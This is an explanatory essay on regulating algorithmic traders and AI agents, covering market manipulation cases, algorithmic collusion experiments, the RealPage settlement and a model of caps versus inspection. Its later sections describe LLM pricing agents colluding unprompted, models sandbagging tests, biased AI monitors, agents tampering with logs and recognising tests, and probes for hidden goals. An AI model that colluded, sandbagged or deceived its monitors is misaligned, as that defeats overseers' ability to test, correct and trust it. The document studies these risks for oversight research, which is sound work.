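FERC's enforcement staff found that JPMorgan broke a specific rule by claiming that a Michigan plant had to run for at least 20 hours at a time. The real minimum was four hours. For the other strategies, the staff relied on a general ban on manipulation. FERC reasoned that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive", so the ban also covers schemes that nobody foresaw. But the ban requires a guilty state of mind. JPMorgan had a presentation describing a successful new strategy that captured the payments. A program that found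 the same bids by trial and error might leave no such record.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Intent is especially important in spoofing. For example, a trader offers 1,000 shares at $10.03, slightly above the market, and then places several large buy orders at $9.97. Other programs treat these as a sign of demand and raise their bids until one buys the 1,000 shares. The trader then cancels the buy orders.

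In US futures markets, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans spoofing, which is bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. The ban depends on intent because a market maker's cancelled order may look just like a spoofer's in the exchange's records, even though only the market maker was willing to trade when placing it. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing after his programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would use decoy orders to move the market.

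Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl, researchers in law and computer science, argued in 2021 that a trading program that learns could manipulate a market without anyone intending it. As in FMSB's example, a program that pursues only profit may learn to place and cancel large orders. The owner never asked for this, and the program has no state of mind that a court would recognize, so a ban that depends on intent may apply to nobody. The researchers raise a similar concern about programs learning to collude.

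*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) tested whether a program could discover how to manipulate a simulated market. The other 900 traders based their trades on a mixture of the share's underlying value, recent price trends and chance. The program started with 10,000 random trading plans, each a list of 800 instructions to buy one share, sell one or do nothing. It kept the 400 most profitable, combined and randomly altered others, and repeated this for 1,500 rounds.

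The winning plan was to buy heavily at the start, which pushed up the price. Traders who followed trends then kept buying and pushed it up further, and the program sold its shares to them at a profit. Mizuta also ran the search on fixed past prices, which the program's trades could not affect. In that case, the program simply bought shares that were cheap compared with their underlying value. A program that learns only from historical prices may therefore be less likely to discover manipulation than one that learns from its effect on a market.

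The simulation shows that such learning is possible, but not how likely it is. Mizuta ran the full search only once, against traders who behaved identically in every trial unless the program's own trades changed prices. Those traders also followed trends closely, with an average weight on trends 100 times their average weight on underlying value. Unlike a spoofer's orders, all of the program's orders were real offers to trade, so a court might not consider its buying deceptive.

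One proposal would ban trading with manipulative effects, whatever the intent. EU law already covers orders likely to give misleading signals, but it excuses traders who had legitimate reasons and followed accepted practice, so a trader's reasons still matter. Strict liability would make those reasons irrelevant, but as Shavell and Yadav pointed out, the harm may exceed what the program's owner can pay. Mizuta suggests requiring a program's builders to prevent manipulation. The regulator would then have to check how they trained and tested the program, which is a form of inspection.

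### The Jane Street case

In July 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating share indices, based mainly on the pattern of its trades (full text in National Stock Exchange of India, *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street*, 2025). Most of the case concerns options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. A put option pays if the index ends below a chosen level, and a call option pays if it ends above that level. On 17 January 2024, the day SEBI examined most closely, trading in these options was 353 times as large as trading in the shares, after adjusting for how strongly options respond to the index. A trader who moved the share prices could therefore change payments in the much larger options market.

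That morning, Jane Street bought ₹43.7bn (about $515m) of the banks' shares and related futures, which SEBI says propped up the index. Meanwhile it bought puts and sold calls, together a ₹321bn bet against the index. From 11:49 it sold almost all of the shares and futures. It lost ₹0.6bn on them and made ₹7.3bn on the options.

SEBI inferred intent because it could find no "plausible economic rationale" for trading on this scale except the effect on the options. It cited a 2018 Supreme Court ruling that nobody deliberately trades at a loss. SEBI alleged manipulation on 21 days and put the unlawful gains at ₹48.4bn ($570m, as converted by Fortune, 2025). It also noted that Jane Street made the share trades through an Indian subsidiary, which avoided a ban on same-day share trading by foreign investors without breaking it.

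Jane Street told its staff that the trades were "basic index arbitrage trading", according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. That would mean it bought the shares and sold the index through options because the options were relatively expensive. According to Global Trading, Jane Street had earlier told SEBI that it was managing its exposure to price changes, an explanation SEBI called "bland". An arbitrageur normally holds similar amounts on both sides, but Jane Street's bet in options was 7.3 times as large as its share purchases, a difference that neither explanation accounts for by itself.

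But SEBI's evidence that Jane Street moved the index is weaker than it looks. SEBI added up the differences between the price of each Jane Street trade and the price of the trade just before it. For the morning's share purchases, the total was equivalent to about 49,000 index points, when the index itself stood at about 47,000. Everyone else's trades added up to slightly more in the other direction. Any impatient buyer will score highly on this measure, because buying at the ask just after someone else has sold at the bid counts as pushing the price up. SEBI also chose most of the days it examined from Jane Street's most profitable ones, so it is hard to know how often the same pattern was unprofitable.

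Jane Street is challenging the order before India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, claiming that earlier reviews had cleared the firm (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). In October its lawyer said that shares in the index had risen while Jane Street was selling (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*). By then Jane Street had deposited the alleged gains, which lifted its trading ban, but it had not resumed trading in India.

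Jane Street also wants SEBI to hand over detailed order logs, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI replied that Jane Street should explain its conduct instead of asking for more documents (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026). On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on the records, and SEBI said it was still investigating (Business Standard, *Jane Street appeal*, 2026). The tribunal has therefore not yet tested whether the trading pattern proves manipulation.

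SEBI has also acted against two related Indian firms. In a similar pattern, they allegedly used futures trades to distort the prices of smaller shares and profit from options (*SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

### When a pattern is enough

Whoever runs a market can change a rule or correct a payment without knowing why traders acted as they did. California's grid operator, CAISO, recalculated past make-whole payments with a corrected formula, and according to the Troutman Energy Report, power sellers were expected to return $52m. For India, a 2025 post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs suggests calculating the index's settlement price over a longer period and capping each trader's activity in the hours before options expire. Both changes would make the index more expensive to manipulate, for a person or a program.

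Punishing someone for manipulation usually requires showing why they acted. A pattern of trades can show this when the trades lose money on their own and pay off only through their effect on something else, as JPMorgan's bids did. The pattern is less convincing when hedging or ordinary market making could produce the same trades.

When a program makes the trades, an investigator could test why it made them. Rerunning the morning of 17 January without the options would show whether Jane Street's software still bought the bank shares, which the trading records can't show. If it did, the purchases would look more like independent trading; otherwise, they probably served the bet on the options. The experiment would require the right version of the code and a record of what triggered each strategy. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs also propose that firms keep such records and every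 version of their code, much as the CFTC once wanted.

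## Can rules stop algorithms that learn not to compete?

SEBI could look for manipulation in a single firm's trades. Collusion is harder to find that way because each seller's price may be legal on its own, and customers lose out only because rivals charge similar prices. Collusion means holding prices or quantities away from the competitive level through mutual restraint, with or without an agreement. Competition law mostly punishes agreements, but two programs may learn to avoid a price war without ever making an agreement. In simulated markets, fines and rules about which sellers customers see have reduced collusion, while telling programs not to collude has done little. The laws and settlements of 2025 and 2026 mainly address software that competitors share, which is a different problem.

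### Why two rivals might hold back

Suppose two firms make the same product for $40 a unit and decide each month how much to sell. The price is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit the two firms sell in total.

| | A sells | B sells | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 40 | 40 | $60 | $800 | $800 |
| Both hold back | 30 | 30 | $70 | $900 | $900 |
| A breaks ranks | 45 | 30 | $62.50 | $1,012.50 | $675 |

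If the firms met only once, each would gain by selling more than 30 units, and they would end up competing. But when they meet every month, B can respond to A's extra sales by selling 40 units from then on. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of $1 earned next month. Holding back is worthwhile for A if

900 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 1,012.50 + 800 · δ ÷ (1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least 112.5 ÷ 212.5, or about 0.53. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the monthly discount factor is about 0.996, so restraint is easy to sustain. Programs that revise prices every few minutes have even less to gain from deviating, because a rival can respond almost immediately.

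Neither firm has to contact the other, and selling 30 units breaks no rule. A regulator could order each to sell 40, but it would need to know their costs and how customers respond to prices. A fine for charging $70 would also penalize a firm whose costs had risen.

### What learning programs have done

Researchers have discussed algorithmic collusion since about 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026). In the best-known experiment, published in 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let competing Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program could see the prices from the previous period, so it could learn to respond to a rival's price cut. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did the same, and both then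 gradually returned to high prices.

*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) also found high prices in a similar market, where two sellers each had a cost of 1 per unit. When the products were close substitutes, the programs charged 1.74, compared with a competitive price of 1.10 and a fully collusive price of 1.89. When the products were more distinct, the programs charged 1.68, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a fully collusive price of 1.93.

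These programs learned very slowly. Johnson and colleagues treated a pair's strategies as settled only once they had stayed the same for 100,000 periods, or more than 270 years for a shop that changed its prices daily. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face rivals that behaved differently from the simulated ones.

The main evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied the spread of pricing software there after 2017. They didn't know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Profit margins rose at stations with nearby competitors but not at those without. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had apparently adopted the software. This suggests the software weakened competition, but it doesn't show whether the programs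 learned not to compete or were designed that way by their suppliers.

Language models may not need a long training period, because they already encode a lot of knowledge about pricing. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes research by Sara Fish and colleagues, who found that such agents quickly reached high prices without being told to collude, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. Delta Air Lines has said that it already uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026).

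The same paper finds that collusion is harder to sustain when agents differ in patience. In the two-firm example, an equal split breaks down if either firm has a discount factor below 0.53, however patient the other is. Experiments with identical agents may therefore overstate the risk of collusion in markets where firms have different goals.

Reading an agent's stated reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models and found that some kept prices high whether or not their explanations matched how they made decisions.

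### Strategy or poor learning?

High prices do not prove that programs have learned to punish each other. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that some seemingly collusive results arise because programs have not explored enough. A program that tries a low price a few times at a bad moment may record it as unprofitable and rarely try it again. If its rival does the same, both end up charging high prices without either deterring the other.

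Better programs should lower prices in a market if Abada and Lambin are right about it, but could raise them further if the programs are using threats. Simulations by Johnson and colleagues provide some support for both explanations. Prices fell when the researchers made the programs less patient, as the theory of threats predicts. But the results also depended heavily on how fast the programs learned and how long they kept experimenting, which should matter less if the programs had found the best strategy.

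Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found both mechanisms among simulated AI traders with private information about a share. The traders earn more as a group if each trades less aggressively, because heavy trading reveals what they know. When others did little random trading, the programs learned to punish any trader that became too aggressive. When others did a lot, the programs learned from bad luck to avoid aggressive trading altogether. A regulator that looked only at profits could mistake one mechanism for the other, although other investors would be worse off in both cases.

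### Choosing which sellers customers see

An online marketplace can reward price cuts without knowing how any seller's program works. In one rule that Johnson and colleagues tested, the marketplace shows shoppers only the cheapest sellers. Suppose it shows just one, and n colluding sellers all charge the same price. It picks among them at random, so each earns an average share π/n of the total profit, π. A seller that charges slightly less takes nearly all of π for one period, but then the others compete and nobody makes a profit. Collusion survives if

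(π/n) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ π, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

For two sellers, the threshold is δ = 0.5, so patient programs can still collude. The simulations used δ = 0.95. Showing every shopper only one seller cut prices by 8% and made shoppers 35% better off when products were close substitutes. When products were more distinct, prices fell by 7%, but shoppers were about 7% worse off because they had less choice.

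A more elaborate rule lets a seller that wins the display keep it, unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set cushion. In the simulated market with more distinct products, two colluding sellers taking turns in the display would charge about 1.80 and earn an average of about 0.276 each per period. With a cushion of 0.30, either could cut its price to 1.30 and keep the display indefinitely, since a rival would have to sell below its cost of 1 to take it away. The seller that cut its price would earn about 0.283 per period, more than it would from colluding. The threat of a price war no longer works, so even extremely patient sellers have a reason to stop colluding.

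At the best settings, prices fell by about 18% for more distinct products, and shoppers were 25% better off. For close substitutes, prices fell by about 15% and shoppers were 75% better off. When the programs also kept track of which seller held the display, shoppers' gain on the more distinct products reached 50%.

However, prices rose sharply again when every shopper saw only one seller. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a hidden seller sold nothing over a wide range of prices, so its program couldn't learn which price was better. Making the cushions larger than necessary also reduced the benefits, though in theory the extra size should have made no difference. A rule that would stop perfectly rational sellers from keeping prices high can therefore work poorly on programs that learn by trial and error.

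In the published version of their paper (2023), Johnson and colleagues conclude that reliable gains may require a marketplace to use sellers' past behaviour and treat them unequally. That could be unpopular with new sellers, who would have to undercut the displayed seller by more than the cushion. The marketplace also has to want lower prices. In these simulations, the elaborate rule would reduce its income from each shopper if it takes a percentage of sales. With more distinct products, it would break even only if the number of shoppers grew by about 2% for every 1% gain in the average shopper's benefit. It might therefore prefer to keep its existing rules, as might stock exchanges that sell speed.

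### Auditing prices for regret

An authority could instead check a seller's decisions afterwards. In the two-firm example, a firm that limits its sales earns $900 when it could have earned $1,012.50 by selling more. The $112.50 difference is its regret. If both firms sell 40 units, neither has any regret, because neither could have earned more that month by selling a different quantity. Persistent regret suggests that a seller is limiting its sales or has learned badly.

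*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) turns this idea into a test that uses a seller's data instead of its code. The test looks separately at each price the seller charged and asks whether another price would have done better in those same periods. The average improvement is called calibrated regret:

R = (1/T) · Σ (best total gain from replacing price p in the periods when the seller charged p)

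where T is the number of periods and the sum covers every price p that the seller used. Suppose a shop charged $10 on 60 days and $12 on 40 days. If it would have made $3 a day more by charging $9 on the $10 days, but could not have improved on $12 on the others, its calibrated regret is (60 × $3 + 40 × $0) ÷ 100 = $1.80 a day.

A simpler test would compare the shop's profit with what the best single price would have earned over all 100 days. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) show in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that this is too weak, because a rival can manipulate a program that passes only this test into charging more than the competitive price.

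The main difficulty is that an auditor can see how many people bought at $10, but not how many would have bought at $9, so a program must sometimes try other prices and record the results. Hartline and colleagues calculate the highest regret consistent with those records, and the seller passes if even that figure is low. Their version drops the earlier test's requirement that a program give every possible price some chance of being chosen. But a competitive seller with poor records could still fail.

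An authority using the audit doesn't have to decide whether high prices come from threats or poor learning, since both leave regret. Hartline and colleagues compare the audit to a per se rule, which makes certain conduct illegal without proof that it did harm. But the audit could also flag a small shop that prices its goods badly, or one that keeps prices steady because its customers dislike frequent changes. The authority would have to set the threshold high enough to spare such shops, which would also leave room for mild collusion.

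### A written ban against a ladder of fines

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether a ban works better with penalties. They built on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which two language-model agents ran firms that sold the same two products. Each firm could make one product for $40 and the other for $50, with the costs reversed for its rival. Without communicating, the agents soon divided the market, and each firm dominated the product it could make more cheaply.

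If demand for each product is the same as in the earlier example, each firm would earn about $1,444 a round by competing. If each sold only the product it makes more cheaply, each would earn $1,800, and the price of both products would rise from about $63 to $70.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran each pair 15 times under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition. In every run, they instructed the agents to maximize long-run profit. One condition added no further rules. Another added a notice that banned agents from colluding, dividing the market or restricting output and warned that someone might monitor their decisions, but no penalty followed.

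The third condition added a simple program that watched the quantities sold and enforced penalties without reading the agents' reasoning. It worked as follows.

1. The detector looked for four signs of collusion: both firms changing output sharply in the same direction, their quantities staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product.
2. If the signs crossed set thresholds, the firm received a public warning.
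3. If they continued, it paid a fine of 35% of its profit for the round, rising to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200.
4. As a last resort, it had to leave the market for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

Each round, the agents received a notice with their current standing and the steps to restore it. A firm that behaved well for two rounds could earn a credit towards lower fines.

The ladder follows Becker's condition that the expected penalty should at least equal the gain. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm about $356 extra per round. A 35% fine on $1,800 costs $630, so it would remove the gain if it were imposed about 56% of the time. A 75% fine would need to be imposed only about 26% of the time.

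The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). The score compared how much the firms specialized, and how much one firm dominated each product, with what theory predicts for competing firms.

| | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
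| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. The average collusion score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for the pair of Grok models but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for the GPT pair. Monitoring and penalties lowered the score for all six pairs, and mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones. The enforcement program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It acted in 81 of the 90 runs, so the agents usually changed their behaviour after a warning or fine instead of avoiding collusion from the start.

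The size of the improvement is harder to interpret because the detector and the score used overlapping measures. An agent could improve its score by spreading its sales across both products, as the notices instructed. Suppose each firm sold 30 units of each product. Both prices would be $70, the same as when the firms divide the market, and each firm would earn $1,500, more than the $1,444 from competing. The detector might pick up the similarity in quantities, but the published score would be 0, indicating no collusion.

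Profits were 16% lower with the rules than without them, which suggests that customers may have benefited. But fines account for part of the difference, and the main results do not include prices. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice in the notices. At the highest rate, the fine takes a firm's whole profit, so the firm's only reason to prefer one profitable quantity over another in that round is the prospect of recovering its standing.

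The researchers adjusted the detector and penalties in pilot runs, then fixed them before collecting the reported results. That makes it less likely that they tuned the rules to chance results, but the rules were still fitted to one small market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just below the thresholds, and that markets with more firms or direct communication need testing. A real authority would also not know the exact costs and demand, which the researchers used to calculate competitive behaviour.

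### Restricting shared software

Competition authorities have made more progress where rivals use the same pricing tool. RealPage, a US company, sells software that recommends apartment rents. In an August 2024 lawsuit, the Justice Department alleged that competing landlords unlawfully shared confidential information through the software, including data on new leases and occupancy. The department also alleged that the software would not recommend rents below a floor based on competitors' data, but could recommend rents above the corresponding ceiling.

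RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025, while denying any wrongdoing. Under the terms described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software generally can't use confidential data from competing landlords when it recommends a rent. RealPage can train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject recommendations, and any limit on price changes must apply equally to rises and falls. A judge approved the settlement in 2026, as WSOC-TV reported, but several states are pursuing their own claims.

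Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360m in that case. The settling defendants also agreed to change their business practices. The court did not decide whether they had colluded.

These terms leave landlords free to use the same software with public data. A critic of the federal settlement told Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. California's law goes further by also covering algorithms that use public data (Alston & Bird, 2025). Since January 2026 it has applied to "common pricing algorithms", which Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* defines as those that have two or more users and draw on competitors'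 data.

But using such a tool is not illegal in itself. A violation still requires a conspiracy or pressure on others to adopt a recommended price, so Mondaq suggests that the law may add little to existing prohibitions. The law does make it easier to bring a case to court. California's law covers all industries, whereas New York's covers only residential property, according to Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith in *AB 325 and SB 763*.

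These rules would probably not cover two sellers whose separate programs learn to avoid a price war, since the sellers share neither confidential data nor a tool. If both used the same language model and fed it each other's public prices, the model might meet California's definition of a common algorithm, but a court would still need evidence of an agreement or coercion.

Even the restrictions on shared software are hard to enforce from outside, because no one can tell from rents alone whether a model used a competitor's lease data or how old the data were. The RealPage settlement therefore provides for a monitor for three years and lets the Justice Department inspect the software's code.

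## How much is it worth to look inside?

Inspection has some value in a case like RealPage's. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows how to calculate what inspection adds once a governor has a good rule. In the paper's simplest model, a well-chosen limit provides most of the benefit. This assumes that the limit holds and that agents do no serious harm outside it.

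### One cap for agents of unknown bias

Suppose a fund lets an AI agent decide each day how much of a $1m budget to invest. The right amount, θ, depends on the day's news, and every value from 0 to 1 (in millions) is equally likely. The agent knows θ but the fund doesn't. The agent always wants to invest θ + b, where b is a bias towards investing too much, and it can borrow to go over budget. The fund knows only how likely each value of b is. It measures harm by the squared error, (a − θ)², where a is the amount invested.

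Without a limit, the loss is b² every day. With a cap of ā, the agent invests θ + b or ā, whichever is smaller. When θ is below ā − b, the cap makes no difference and the loss is still b². When θ is higher, the agent invests ā and the loss is (ā − θ)². Averaging over all values of θ gives

L(ā) = ā · b² − (2/3) · b³ + (1 − ā)³ ÷ 3

The fund then averages over the possible biases. Raising the cap slightly changes the expected loss at the rate E[b²] − (1 − ā)², where E[b²] is the average squared bias. The best cap makes this rate zero. The average squared bias equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so

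best cap = 1 − √(mean² + variance)

A tighter cap prevents more overinvestment but makes the agent invest too little on days when the fund should invest nearly everything. The formula balances the two errors. It applies as long as the cap it gives is at least as large as every possible bias.

If b is 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability, the mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.01, so the best cap is 1 − √0.05 = 0.776, or $776,000. If the fund could inspect the agent and learn b first, it would set the cap at 1 − b, which is 0.9 when b is 0.1 and 0.7 when b is 0.3. The loss for a known bias is then b² − 4b³/3. The expected losses are as follows.

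| Possible biases | No cap | One cap | Cap set after inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.0500 | 0.0332 | 0.0313 |
| 0 or 0.4 | 0.0800 | 0.0436 | 0.0373 |

The single cap achieves 90% of the possible improvement in the first row and 85% in the second. Inspection adds more in the second row because the agents differ more, so a cap that suits one agent is a poor fit for the other.

The fund can't get the same information by asking the agents. If it offered a looser cap to agents that reported a small bias, the most biased agents would report a small bias too. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, when the formula applies, no menu of permitted actions does better than a single cap for all agents.

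Inspection is worth more if the governor can act on it more precisely. Suppose the fund charges the agent 2t for each unit it invests, and the agent weighs this charge against its own squared error. The agent then invests θ + b − t. A fund that knows b can set t = b and eliminate the loss, a method Bergemann and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper. A fund that doesn't know b does best by setting t to the mean bias, which leaves a loss equal to the variance: 0.01 in the first example and 0.04 in the second. Inspection would eliminate that loss, so it would be worth five or six times as much as with a cap. But, like any fee, the charge works only if the fund knows how the agent weighs money against its own goal.

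### Less bias or less uncertainty

A developer can try to reduce an agent's average bias, which Bergemann and colleagues call alignment, or reduce the uncertainty about that bias, which they call interpretability. They measure interpretability by the variance of the designer's beliefs about the bias b, so the term covers anything that makes the bias more predictable, including behavioural tests.

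The mean and variance of an agent's bias are substitutes in setting the cap, because the formula depends only on mean² + variance. An agent whose bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 needs the same cap as one whose bias is certainly 0.224. But the two are complements in value, so reducing one makes it more worthwhile to reduce the other. The figures below compare an uncertain bias with one that always equals the mean.

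| Possible biases | Loss when uncertain | Loss at the mean bias | Gain from certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.2 | 0.0154 | 0.0087 | 0.0068 |
| 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.0332 | 0.0293 | 0.0039 |
| 0.3 or 0.5 | 0.0726 | 0.0747 | −0.0021 |

An agent with a small average bias gets a loose cap, so its errors depend mainly on its objective, and uncertainty about that objective leads to worse outcomes. A badly biased agent gets a tight cap, which already prevents many of its errors.

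In the last row, more uncertainty lowers the loss. The row compares two ways of training agents, one that always produces a bias of 0.4 and another that produces 0.3 or 0.5. Under a tight cap, raising the bias from 0.4 to 0.5 adds less harm than lowering it to 0.3 prevents. Inspection would still help, because a fund that learned which of the two agents it had could cut its loss further, to 0.0687. In a similar numerical example, Bergemann and colleagues find that a designer who can set a cap should accept more unpredictability in training, in return for a lower average bias, than a designer who can't.

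### Agents that hide their abilities

AI companies test their models before release and base the conditions of release partly on the results. That may give a model an incentive to sandbag, or deliberately perform worse on a test than it could. Bergemann and colleagues include sandbagging in their theoretical model by letting agents differ in the highest action they can take, so a capable agent can fail a hard test on purpose but a weak one can't pass it.

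Suppose a weak agent can invest at most 0.6 and has a bias of 0.3, while a strong one can invest up to 1 and has a bias of 0.1. The fund wants to cap the strong agent at 0.9, and the weak one can't exceed 0.6 anyway. The strong agent gets more freedom by showing what it can do, so it has no reason to underperform on a test. When more capable agents are less biased, testing works as well as knowing each agent's ability and bias.

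Now suppose the weak agent can invest up to 0.8 and has a bias of 0.1, while the strong one can invest up to 1 and has a bias of 0.4. The fund would like to cap the strong agent at 0.6 and leave the weak one alone, but the strong agent could then deliberately fail the test and invest up to 0.8. The fund does best by giving both the same cap, 0.708 if they are equally common, so testing is futile. Inspection that revealed their true abilities would cut the expected loss by about a tenth, from 0.0468 to 0.0423.

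If bias first rises with ability and then falls, the best policy sets a single cap for agents of middling ability and loosens it for those that prove very capable. In the model, restricting higher scorers more tightly gives agents a reason to sandbag, and a developer would want this same policy if more capable models were more dangerous. The model doesn't predict how bias varies with ability in real AI systems.

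### Agents that check each other

Governors might also use one agent's behaviour to learn about another. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, two agents both receive a high signal when the state is good. When the state is bad, one of them, chosen at random, receives a low signal instead. An agent with a high signal believes there is a two-thirds chance that its partner's signal is also high, while an agent with a low signal is certain that its partner's is high. The designer scores each report by how well the beliefs of an agent with that signal predict the partner's report. Honesty then earns a higher expected score than lying, and the designer can scale up the scores until the difference outweighs any gain from lying.

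This requires rewards that cost nothing and have no upper limit, and a designer who knows what each kind of agent believes about the others. Honest reporting is also only one possible equilibrium. The agents might coordinate on false reports instead, and Bergemann and colleagues leave preventing this collusion to future work.

A designer can also make two agents with opposite biases compete. If the designer knows how the biases are related, it can tie each agent's reward to the difference between their actions. The designer can infer both biases from that difference, and the rewards then cancel them. In theory, this makes the remaining error as small as the designer likes. The method would fail if the biases were unrelated.

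One AI can inspect another and set its limits, but the inspector may be biased too. Suppose the fund hires a monitor that can see b but prefers to invest 0.1 too much. In the first example, the monitor would leave the less biased agent uncapped and cap the other at 0.9 instead of 0.7. The fund's expected loss would be 0.0367, higher than the 0.0332 it gets from using one cap without inspection.

Bergemann and colleagues can correct this by restricting the monitor to a particular menu of reward schedules. If the monitor misreports the agent's bias, it gets a schedule that makes the agent take an extreme action on some days, and the monitor likes that less than the result of reporting honestly. A real fund might hesitate to rely on this threat because a mistake by the monitor would cost the fund so much.

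### One agent in a thousand

These results assume that the fund can enforce its cap, that the harm an agent can do under the cap is bounded, and that the fund knows everything about the agent's preferences except b. The results depend heavily on the first two assumptions when some agents are rare but very dangerous.

Suppose the first example also includes a one-in-a-thousand chance that the agent has a bias of 10. Without a cap, an agent with that bias would invest about $10m too much, and the expected loss would triple from 0.05 to 0.15. With a cap, it would invest the maximum every day, but the expected loss would rise by only about 0.0001, and the best cap would barely move, from 0.776 to 0.775. The simple formula no longer applies because this bias is larger than the cap, and using it would give a needlessly tight cap of 0.613. An enforceable cap makes even an extreme agent fairly harmless,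 so there is almost nothing to gain from finding it in advance.

The result reverses if the harm falls outside the cap. Suppose the rare agent leaks the fund's client records, causing a loss of 100 on the same scale. This adds 0.1 to the expected loss, with or without the cap. Perfect inspection would remove that 0.1, which is more than 50 times the 0.0019 it was worth before. The fund could try to write another rule against leaks, but only if it thought of them beforehand. Testing might not reveal the danger either, since a random sample of 1,000 agents has a 37% chance of containing no such agent.

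### Diagnosis, warning and attribution

In the model, inspection reveals one number before the fund sets its cap. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a wider role in which overseers audit AI models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards.

Investigators need to know what caused an incident in order to prevent the next one. A cap can limit the damage without explaining it, and explanations can come slowly, as they did after the 2010 flash crash. AI agents can be easier to investigate because many write out their reasoning as they work. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, points out that plenty of evidence in reasoning traces and logs made misbehaviour in recent incidents much easier to notice, but warns that this helps only as long as agents can't tamper with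 the records. Developers can also examine a model's internals. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, includes an analysis of the internal representations behind the model's destructive actions.

Inspection may also give a warning before an agent acts, even if the agent's record looks harmless. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 appears largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations. A model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognizes the test, although Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour.

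Attribution matters when the law depends on intent, as US spoofing rules do. A position limit applies equally to a manipulator and to a program with a bug, but a court may need to tell them apart and decide who is responsible. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability.

### How reliable inspection is today

A probe is one of the least compute-intensive tools for inspecting a language model. It is a small program that learns to classify the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, some containing statements that contradicted facts given earlier in the conversation. They then tested the probes on AI agents working on ordinary tasks. Some of the agents also had instructions to pursue a hidden side task.

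The accuracy measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 50%. The best probes scored 98.7% on one set of tasks and 98.0% on another, while the best monitors that read only the agents' actions scored 97.7% and 97.6%. The probes were therefore only slightly more accurate than these monitors, although they take far less compute to run.

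Probes added much more when the visible behaviour was identical. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. With the models' reasoning removed, nobody could have told the transcripts apart, so no rule based on outputs could have separated the lies from the honest denials. A probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. However, the training data were mostly artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts included any reasoning, so the probes may do worse on agents in everyday use.

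A probe with a high AUROC can also miss most of the rare cases it is meant to detect when false alarms must be kept low. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed the work of Gemini agents through a different model and applied a probe to that model's activations. The probe's AUROC for detecting falsified information was 97.9%, but it caught only 18.9% of cases when set to raise false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, and 56.8% when set to 2%.

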